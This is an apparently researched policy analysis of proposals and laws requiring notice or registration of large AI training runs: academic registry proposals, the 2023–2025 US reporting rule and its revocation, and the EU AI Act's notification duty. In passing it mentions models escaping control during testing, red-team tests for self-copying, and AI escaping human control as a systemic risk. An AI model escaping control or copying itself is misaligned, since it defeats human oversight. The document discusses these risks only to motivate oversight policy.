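A country's satellites and radars detect another country's missile launch within minutes, so it can easily check the launch against the notice and see if none was given. Seismometers allow the same check for a large explosion. A training run has no such signature, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are computing. Warheads inside missiles were similarly hard to verify from outside, so New START relied on inspections.

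A launch notice reveals little more than a date and two places, most of which the recipient will learn anyway when the missile flies. A notice of a training run that gave only the planned compute, location and dates would reveal almost as little. If it also had to describe the data or the model's design, it would be more like the Vienna Document's lists of units and equipment, and states or companies would have more reason to withhold it in a crisis. Russia and China are allowed to leave two launches a year unannounced. Training runs could have a similar small quota, though one secret run could matter much more than one secret missile test.

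Reciprocity is possible between the United States and China, since both have developers that carry out large training runs. It hardly exists between a company and its own government, because the company gets no report in return. However, a government can fine a company for not reporting, whereas nobody could fine Russia for failing to give notice.

A developer also gains much less from giving notice of a training run than a country does from giving notice of a missile test. The 1988 agreement has lasted because a foreign government could mistake a test launch for an attack and retaliate within minutes, and a developer has no reason to fear that response to a training run.

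The rules on military exercises are the closest match for a compute threshold, because both need a number and a definition of what counts towards it. The Vienna Document sets separate limits for troops, tanks, other armoured vehicles and artillery, and an exercise that reaches any one of them must be notified. This makes it harder to stay below the threshold by cutting a single figure. A rule for training runs could set limits on both total FLOP and the number of chips. It would still need to say when two runs count as one, since Russia's exercises under separate commands would have stayed below any numerical limit.

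## Proposals for a registry of training runs, from 2023

A government that collects notices of individual training runs in a registry can see how many large runs are under way, who is responsible for them, and whether a model on sale has an entry. But most of the registries that researchers have proposed since 2023 would list finished models rather than runs.

### National registries

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that each country register generative models, which produce text, images or other content, starting slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the model or the data.

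The proposal would make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so customers would ask developers for proof of registration. A developer that filed a deceptive description would at least lose its registration, and therefore the right to sell. The proposal sets no date for registering, but a developer could probably wait until training was over, since an entry must describe known capabilities and the ban applies to deployment and use.

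The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between prominent Chinese and Western scientists, came closer to proposing a registry of runs. At a meeting near Oxford, IDAIS (2023) recommended mandatory registration for creating, selling or using models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies. This requirement would apply early, from a model's creation, but a capability threshold is hard to apply before training. The next statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Beijing, added compute thresholds and recommended that countries register "training runs" as well as models. Six months later in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed an international body to ensure that states adopt registration. None of the three statements specifies what a registry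 entry should contain.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, contains the most detailed plan. It proposes registering any model that has at least 10¹² active parameters or was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP or 10¹⁴ tokens. For models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, the compute threshold would be 10²³ FLOP. Developers that failed to register would be fined a share of their turnover, and business customers could also be fined for using an unregistered model.

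| Proposal | What goes on the list | When | Who files | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | Generative models slightly above GPT-4 | No date, but in effect before deployment | Developers | Government, in confidence |
| IDAIS, Oxford, 2023 | Models above a capability threshold, including copies | On creation, sale or use | Not specified | Governments |
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Models and training runs above compute or capability thresholds | Not specified | Not specified | Governments, for AI within their borders |
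| IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | Models | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Models above any one of several thresholds | Before public release, with updates twice a year | Developers | Approved officials; the public can check only whether a model has an entry |

Developers often release many versions of a model. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was originally a family of eight. McKernon and colleagues would therefore let a developer register a family together and file a full new entry only for a version about 20 per cent larger than the biggest so far in parameters, data or compute. If each version were compared only with the one before it, five upgrades of 15 per cent each would double a model's size without a full new entry, although the change should still appear in the twice-yearly update. Comparing each version with the last full entry would prevent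 this.

### Registering before training or before release

McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration. In the United States, companies must register new drugs before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture. But early information about a model is less reliable, and developers train many models that they never release, so they propose registration just before release. They acknowledge that a model could do harm sooner, for instance if it were stolen or escaped control during testing, and that governments should eventually monitor development too.

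This is the weakest part of the plan, because a government can already see released models but can't see those a company keeps for its own staff. Staged entries, like the questionnaires on nuclear plants, would solve much of the reliability problem. An abandoned run would need only a line recording that it had ended.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers rather than particular models. A list of developers would be short and easy to keep up to date, but it wouldn't show when a training run was about to start.

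### International versions

A new international agency could hold the registry. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, Robert Trager of Oxford University called for an international reporting regime for both AI developers and the companies that rent out computing power. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), he argued that a developer could avoid domestic rules by splitting a run among several providers and countries. Each country might then see only a part that fell below its threshold. An agency with all the entries could add the parts together, but governments would have to trust its staff with confidential information about their leading companies.

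Countries could instead keep the details in national registries and exchange summaries. McKernon and colleagues prefer national registries because a national government can impose fines, and they suggest that one country could accept a registration made in another. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines government AI safety institutes telling each other that a company plans to start training on 1 September. Governments would probably accept this more readily than a central list, but they would learn nothing about a run that the home government had missed or chosen to leave out.

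An agency could also certify each country's rules without reading individual entries. Trager and colleagues proposed such an agency in 2023, the International AI Organisation, modelled partly on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), the organisation would suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues themselves want a network of safety institutes with the power to pause development, which goes well beyond a registry.

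Belfield's International AI Agency, like the IAEA, would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of the technology. It would directly monitor companies and their computing clusters as well as governments. States whose rules it had not certified could not import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. They could not get around this restriction simply by stockpiling chips, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

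Belfield expects the agency to take years or decades to build. National institutes would first test models and share their findings, and governments would agree on standards at AI summits. The agency would then start with simple checks, such as whether a developer had notified its government about a model now on the market. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. Until those inspections began, the agency could easily miss a run whose model never reached the market.

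Critics of the comparison with the IAEA say that governments don't agree on the danger, that software is too intangible to inspect, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that model tests will supply evidence about the danger, that frontier training needs huge, visible facilities, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The point about facilities only partly answers the objection about inspection, since finding a data centre doesn't show which training runs are happening inside it.

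Membership is a harder problem. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, given US-China rivalry, China's objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. Without China, the agency would lack information about its members' main competitor, whose training runs they would most like to know about. Belfield also assumed that national reporting duties would grow stricter, but the United States revoked its own in January 2025. In summer 2026, the United States sent a working-level representative to a summit session, who emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

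The three designs also differ in what happens when an entry is missing. A central agency could ask the company or its government for an explanation. Governments that exchange summaries could ask each other, but would have no further remedy unless they had agreed on one. Under Belfield's scheme, the whole country could lose access to chips. That is a drastic response to one company's missing form, so the agency would probably reserve it for governments that refused to enforce registration at all.

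### The UN register of space objects

The UN has kept a public list of satellites since 1962. Since 1976, a convention has also required each of its members to keep a national registry and report its entries to the UN. Each report gives the launching state, the date and place of launch, the orbit and the satellite's general function.

Most satellites are registered. Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects*, compared the UN register with their own list of 7,113 satellites and other payloads launched up to the end of 2014, built from American tracking data, published information and astronomical observations. By July 2017, states had registered 94.6 per cent of them. In 2023, UNOOSA, the UN's space office, counted 15,550 registered satellites out of almost 17,000, or roughly 92 per cent. By July 2025 the share was about 88 per cent, according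 to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*. These counts may not cover exactly the same objects, but they suggest that registration is not keeping up with launches.

The entries are also late. The convention calls for them "as soon as practicable" after launch, but they usually take one to two years, and about 140 came ten years or more after launch. In July 2017, only 35 per cent of payloads launched in 2015 had an entry on the UN's public pages, partly because the UN was slow to publish what it received. After it added recent American, Russian and Chinese data that December, Jakhu and colleagues put the share for all launches up to the end of 2016 at 93.8 per cent. A similar delay would make a registry of training runs almost useless as a warning, since a run lasts only months.

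Jakhu and colleagues also examined why 326 older gaps occurred. They classed only 17 as probably deliberate and 71 as accidents, including eight American payloads from September 2013 that officials forgot to register. Another 51 occurred because it was unclear who should register the object. For example, a French company launched Protostar 1 in 2008 for the American subsidiary of a Bermuda-based firm, and none of the three governments registered it. The same could easily happen to a training run if a company based in one country rented a data centre in another. A registry would need a rule that names one responsible government in advance.

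The orbits that states report for their satellites mostly match the tracking data, but the purposes they give are often vague or misleading. In 2013, the United States registered a photographic spy satellite under a description that mentioned "weather or communications". The UN records such entries because the convention gives it no clear authority to question them. States seem to report more accurately when others can check the facts, which is a bad sign for a registry of training runs, since those are harder to check than orbits.

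Satellite operators do file early when they need something in return. To get radio frequencies, they apply through their governments to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN body. According to *Critical registrations along the satellite lifecycle* (Glaude, Marchetti and O'Donnell, 2025), this process starts before launch, and the ITU records the frequencies only after governments have coordinated to avoid interference. Operators need usable frequencies to run a satellite properly, but they can manage without an entry in the UN register. *The need to improve registration practices* recommends changing this by making registration a condition of market access for commercial satellites, much as Hadfield and colleagues would for AI models.

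### Objections

One objection to a registry is that only honest developers will register. Hadfield and colleagues largely accept this. They expect most registrants to be harmless, and argue that companies that avoid such a simple duty will show they are worth investigating. But the authority would have to learn of the evasion from someone else. A missing entry also wouldn't prove bad faith, since accidental gaps in the space register clearly outnumbered those that were probably deliberate. The ban on using unregistered models is a better answer for companies that sell to the public, because their customers have a reason to check, but it doesn't address secret runs for internal use. For those, a report from the company that rents out the chips, as Trager suggests, would be more useful than another duty on the developer.

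A registry could also develop into a licensing system in stages. McKernon and colleagues say their registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing and compulsory off switches among the later rules it could support. Belfield explicitly describes a progression in which companies first notify the government of a planned run, then submit a risk assessment, and may eventually need a regulator's approval. At the first IDAIS meeting, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that developers who can't demonstrate safety should not be allowed to build their systems, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

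The worry is reasonable, since several supporters do want to go further. However, legislators can refuse, and the UN has kept its space register for more than 60 years without gaining the power to block a launch. The registry proposals themselves pose a more immediate risk, because if using an unregistered model is illegal and officials can cancel a registration, they can already take a model off the market. A law could limit this power by requiring officials to accept every complete entry and letting developers appeal removals in court.

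Theft is a danger because a registry would hold information about every leading developer in one place. McKernon and colleagues warn that entries could help saboteurs find data centres, rivals copy designs and criminals learn how to misuse a model. They propose collecting only what the registry needs and restricting access to approved officials. Their proposed entry still covers the model's architecture, hardware, training data, security and test results. A list of training runs could include much less, perhaps only the developer, the planned compute and the dates, and officials could ask for more about a particular run.

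Secrecy also makes missing entries harder to find. Jakhu and colleagues could find the gaps in the space register because anyone can read it and compare it with what is in orbit. If only officials can read a registry of training runs, they will have to look for the missing entries themselves. The public lookup that McKernon and colleagues propose would let journalists and customers help, but only with models already on sale.

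## The United States reporting rule, October 2023 to January 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report on their largest models, including ones they only planned to train. The Commerce Department surveyed developers in January 2024 and in September proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the quarterly system had started.

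### What section 4.2 required

The duty applied to companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", a potential dual-use foundation model. The order used this term for a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It also set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, to apply until Commerce chose its own figures (Federal Register, 2023).

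Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they kept those weights secure. They also had to submit the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour and other flaws. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, issued guidance on red-teaming, these results had to include any tests of whether the model could help make biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence real events or copy itself.

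Anyone who owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the combined peak of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a company able to train a reportable model within a month would usually have had to report its machines too.

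The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their computing power for a large training run. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. This part of the order relied on the president's emergency economic powers.

The requirement for developers and cluster owners to report relied on the Defense Production Act, a law Congress passed during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president collect information to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explains that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one about AI in 1994. Nobody had used it in this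 way to require an industry to keep reporting indefinitely.

### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. That month the White House announced that Commerce had begun requiring reports, which probably meant this survey, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that handles export controls and industry surveys, later called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

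The bureau wrote in its notice of the proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), that it had collected the information from companies and that those with complete answers would not have to submit them again. It did not name the companies or describe their answers.

Some of the questions can be guessed from a later comment by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group. SIIA (2024) asked the bureau to revise its questions about benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators. It thought the bureau overestimated these evaluators, who are rarely in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release.

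The companies probably had more to report about their plans than about finished models above the threshold. In September 2024, the bureau still believed that "all or virtually all models in use" had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

### How quarterly reporting would have worked

Under the proposed rule, a company would have to notify the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. The definition of training was broad and included fine-tuning. According to a note, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

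Acquiring or building a large cluster also triggered a notice. The bureau kept the order's threshold for computing power but counted only clusters whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100. Both duties applied to American organisations, including their foreign branches, and to US citizens, permanent residents and any individual in the country. Training a model abroad did not by itself exempt an American company from reporting.

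| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company emails a notice of current activities and those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Bureau sends its questions | None |
| Company answers the questions | 30 calendar days after receiving them |
| Company resubmits an incomplete notice or answer | 14 calendar days after the bureau points out the problem, repeated if necessary |
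| Company answers any clarification questions | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |
| Company with nothing more to report confirms this by email | Each of the next seven quarterly dates |

Suppose that in June a company plans a run to start on 1 September. It reports the run on 15 July, and the bureau sends its questions a week later. The answers are due on 21 August, which leaves the bureau only 11 days to follow up before training begins. If the company doesn't decide on the run until 20 July, its first notice isn't due until 15 October, six weeks after training begins.

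The notice itself could be very short, since the proposed rule said only that it must identify the activity. The bureau would get the details through its questions, which had to address four topics:

- current and planned training, including its physical and digital security;
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they are protected;
- red-teaming results and what the company has done to meet its safety objectives;
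- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

The bureau could also ask about other subjects. According to Mayer Brown, a company that didn't comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for those responsible. The fine would hardly matter to a company that could afford such a run, but prison might well matter to its executives.

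The seven statements of "no applicable activities" were a useful addition. A company that reported a run in April 2025 and had nothing to report afterwards would have had to keep confirming this until January 2027. If it then trained another large model in secret, it would have had to lie to the government in writing or fail to send an email the bureau was expecting. A company that had never filed a notice would not have had to send these statements, so the bureau would have had to find out about its first run in some other way.

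The bureau promised to treat all answers as confidential business information. Section 705 forbids disclosing them unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence.

### How often to report

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that answering the new survey would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Several trade groups divided the 5,000 hours by 15 companies and got 333 hours per company, about two months' work for one person. This is the lowest average the estimate allows, though the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it the maximum. If only five companies were above the thresholds, the average would be 1,000 hours.

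The Chamber, SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said the reports would take much longer than that, though none of them gave a figure. The Chamber pointed out that a company would need contributions from the people who run its clusters, test its models, forecast demand and handle its legal affairs. The Chamber wanted one report a year. SIIA and CCIA (2024) would have accepted two, and CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions. Bullock reports that Anthropic wanted reports every six months and more time to respond.

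MIRI (2024) thought quarterly reports were about right but worried that a company could start a risky run just after filing and not have to report it for three months. It proposed an extra report, perhaps within one business week, whenever a company decided on a large run that it hadn't included in its last notice. It also wanted the interval between reports to follow the typical length of a large run, so that reports would become more frequent if training got faster.

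Requiring companies to report unplanned runs within a week would have improved the rule more than any change in the filing schedule. Developers often settle on a run so late that many runs would first become definite between two filing dates. Filing twice a year instead of quarterly would double the time between those dates. Annual filing would be worse still, because a notice that looks six months ahead covers only half the year. With the extra report, the regular notices could probably have come twice a year without much loss, which would have met Anthropic's request and part of the trade groups'.

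In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) also asked for reports within a week, but about unexpected dangerous abilities rather than new runs. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel for employees who thought their company's report was misleading, and a registry of large collections of chips for checking companies' reports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, likewise called for a voluntary channel for staff and outsiders in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

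The proposed rule also didn't specify a step, such as approval of a budget, at which a company's idea for a model became a plan it had to report. Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gave the example of a startup with an early idea for a large model and no money to train it.

Mozilla also worried about volunteers on open-source projects, who may not know who runs a project or how large its model will become. The proposed rule did not make clear whether an American volunteer had to report a project that eventually crossed the threshold.

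### What to collect and where to keep it

The trade groups wanted the bureau to request less information. SIIA warned that too much information could obscure what mattered to national security. According to Bullock, OpenAI asked the bureau to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

MIRI wanted much more, including each cluster's chip inventory, power use and emergency shutdown procedures. It also asked for information about cloud customers below the computing threshold, in case they were splitting up their work to avoid reporting. Chaudhry wanted the raw data from red-teaming, because an average score can hide a rare but dangerous result, and anonymous profiles of the testers, because an inexperienced tester may miss such a result. METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities,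 suggested referring companies to the guidance NIST had drafted by then.

Most of the information on MIRI's list would have been of little use in an early notice and dangerous if the wrong people obtained it. To limit that danger, MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. The strictest would cover training methods that could help a rival build powerful models, and details of where companies kept their model weights. Test results could go to selected agencies such as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, and harmless general information could circulate more freely.

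SIIA was worried that companies would have to send even the short notices by email. It pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email gives no protection if an intruder can read the whole inbox. It suggested a secure web portal like one the government already used for software suppliers. SIIA also asked the bureau to clarify whether the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, while CCIA and the Chamber wanted an explicit exemption. The act's ban on disclosure already gave companies considerable protection from such requests.

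### The dispute over legal authority

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, wanted the bureau to withdraw the whole proposal, arguing that Biden was misusing emergency powers when there was no emergency. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible shortages and production crises, and that parts of the order went beyond what the act allows. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, when he said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from companies would intrude on the people who owned and worked in them.

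Bullock considers this a reasonable objection to the policy but a weak legal argument. The act does not limit surveys to a single occasion, and its definition of national defence now includes homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had also used the act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock seems to be right about the wording of section 705, which lets the president collect information, because the proposed rule would only have required companies to provide information.

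The companies that would have had to report were less hostile. Bullock found that a few leading developers had commented and none objected to mandatory reporting in principle. He therefore thought a lawsuit unlikely and expected the requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposal but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

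### Revocation

Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump won the presidential election less than four weeks later. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

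The revocation of Biden's order removed the instruction to set up the reporting system, and the bureau never put the proposed rule into force. It is unclear whether the bureau formally withdrew the proposal, or what the government did with the survey answers from 2024. The ban on disclosing those answers comes from the Defense Production Act rather than from Biden's order, so it should have survived the revocation. The department also kept the general power to survey industry that a 2012 order had delegated to it. It could have sent developers another survey, but it no longer had a presidential order to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2026 order again addressed oversight of advanced models but made it voluntary.

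Grok-3, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data, was released in February 2025. If the rule had been in force during the year before that, xAI would have had to report the training run, and the bureau could have compared the notice with the model.

The survey provides the only practical evidence, and it is limited. It suggests that a government can use an old statute to get answers from a handful of large developers within months and without litigation. But nobody outside the government can tell how complete or accurate the answers were. The survey also does not show whether companies would have reported new runs on time, which was the main purpose of the quarterly notices.

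The executive order made the survey possible within 90 days, but it also allowed a new president to end the programme without Congress. If Congress had written the duty into law, as the Center for AI Policy wanted, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it. His administration could have enforced it weakly or raised the thresholds, but companies would still have had a legal duty to report.

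## The European Union duty to notify, from 2024

The European Union put its duty to notify in legislation, the AI Act, so no single leader can revoke it as Trump revoked the American order. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The duty applies to the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops a model capable of many tasks and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based.

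Article 51 of the Act sets the criteria for classifying models as having "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as cyber-attacks, help with biological weapons, and AI that escapes human control. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to meet that test. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

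Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider doesn't need the Commission's consent and can start or continue training in the meantime.

### When the two weeks start

The words "becomes known" can bring the deadline forward by weeks. According to Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, developers plan training and allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The European Commission went further in its July 2025 guidelines and said that, since this planning comes before the main pre-training run, providers should estimate a model's total compute before they start that run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two weeks begin.

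Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model finishes its estimate on 1 June and starts training on 20 June. Its notice is due by 15 June, five days before the run. If it finishes the estimate on 19 June instead, the notice is due by 3 July, 13 days into the run. A provider that follows the guidelines must therefore notify no later than about two weeks into the run, even if it leaves the estimate until the last moment.

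If the duty began only when the model met the threshold, the notice would come much later. A cluster of 16,384 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 18 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider could then wait another two weeks to give notice, until about halfway through the 64-day run.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, even after release. If it plans for 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later decides to add a long round of reinforcement learning, it may have to notify at that point. Monitoring also matters because the Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent in estimates. A provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith does not have to notify, although the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

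The Commission's reading may not survive a legal challenge. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines call for a notice when a model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, which is arguably a less demanding test than the Act's "will be met". A provider could argue that it doesn't know the threshold will be met until the run is well under way, because runs fail and budgets change.

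The Commission expects providers to document the method and assumptions behind their estimate. But a provider can still delay the estimate, and neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies an earlier step, such as reserving a cluster, that would start the notification period.

### Arguing for an exception

The notice can be very short. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. The guidelines don't mention the run's dates or the data centre's location. According to the guidelines, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has separate practical guidance for providers who need to notify.

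A provider can use its notice to argue that its model is an exception, most directly by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, parameter count, training data and training techniques. A provider that seeks an exception may therefore have to disclose far more than one that accepts the rules.

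Early notice makes these arguments harder to win. The Act lets a provider present them "with its notification", and a provider that notifies before training has only forecasts, which are unreliable for specific capabilities. Six months later it might have a much better case, with test scores from the finished model, but Article 52 doesn't clearly provide for a second attempt.

The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for an exception. In its view, a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still presents systemic risk, and the provider must keep managing it. Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and let it respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider must meet all the duties while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. They can return if the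 facts change substantially or the provider's information turns out to be wrong.

The models that count as "the most advanced" will change over time, and the Commission says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A language model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP should have a fairly good case now that the largest runs are probably above 10²⁶ FLOP. This somewhat weakens complaints that the threshold is too low, though a small company would still have to prepare the case and wait for an answer.

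### Models that nobody reported

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so the provider cannot postpone them by staying silent.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *Chapter V*, a page by the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces the criteria, which include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. For these models, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

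The Commission has to find out about an unreported model before it can designate it. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to models the office may have missed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announces a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. Whistleblowers are probably the best hope of discovering an unannounced run, because outside experts and customers mostly see models after release.

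Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a large developer, this is a far more serious threat than the $10,000 fine under the American proposal. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

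Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Journalists and competitors could check the list for missing models, much as researchers found gaps in the UN's register of satellites. The list probably wouldn't include models still in training, since a company can treat their existence as a trade secret.

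### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk. Signing it doesn't replace the Article 52 notice, and the Code's safety and security chapter sets further deadlines tied to that notice.

Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before releasing the model, a signatory must finalise a safety framework that describes in general how it assesses and limits systemic risks. By release, it must also give the AI Office a report that describes the model, its risk assessment and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim version.

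The Commission gets a short notice around the start of training and a much fuller report at release, which resembles the staged reporting of nuclear plants. But the second deadline depends on the release date, so a company that keeps a finished model for its own staff for six months can also delay the report by six months.

By early February 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed. Companies that have not signed the Code must show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

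The Code is meant to apply only until European technical standards replace it. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so the Code will probably remain in use for some time.

### Runs outside the duty

A developer that trains a very large model purely for research may have nothing to report. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In its guidelines, the Commission still expects early notice from providers that are training a model, or planning to, "with a view to placing the model on the market". If a developer decides only later to sell its research model in the EU, the first notice could come months after training ended.

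Keeping a model in-house doesn't always exempt a company from the duty. According to the European Commission, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that screens customers' requests would probably be covered. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that a developer uses only to speed up its own AI research, which is one of the uses governments would most want to know about.

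A company can also sell a model everywhere except in the EU. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU. That makes it harder for outsiders to judge which models required a notice.

### Practice up to December 2026

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duty to notify begins |
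| 16 August 2025 | Notices due for models already trained, in training or planned, if the provider intends to release them after 2 August |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 to comply |

The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed some of its other rules, but the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 52* still includes the two-week deadline and the duty to publish a list.

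As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither that list nor the number of notices it had received. It may have good reasons to withhold details of unreleased models, but trade secrets hardly explain why it hasn't listed models already on sale to the public in Europe. As with the American survey of 2024, outsiders can't tell how many companies reported, or whether they did so before training.

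In the first year, the Commission relied on cooperation because it could not punish anyone. It waited months for access to Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, according to Stan. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The Commission also sent copyright questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

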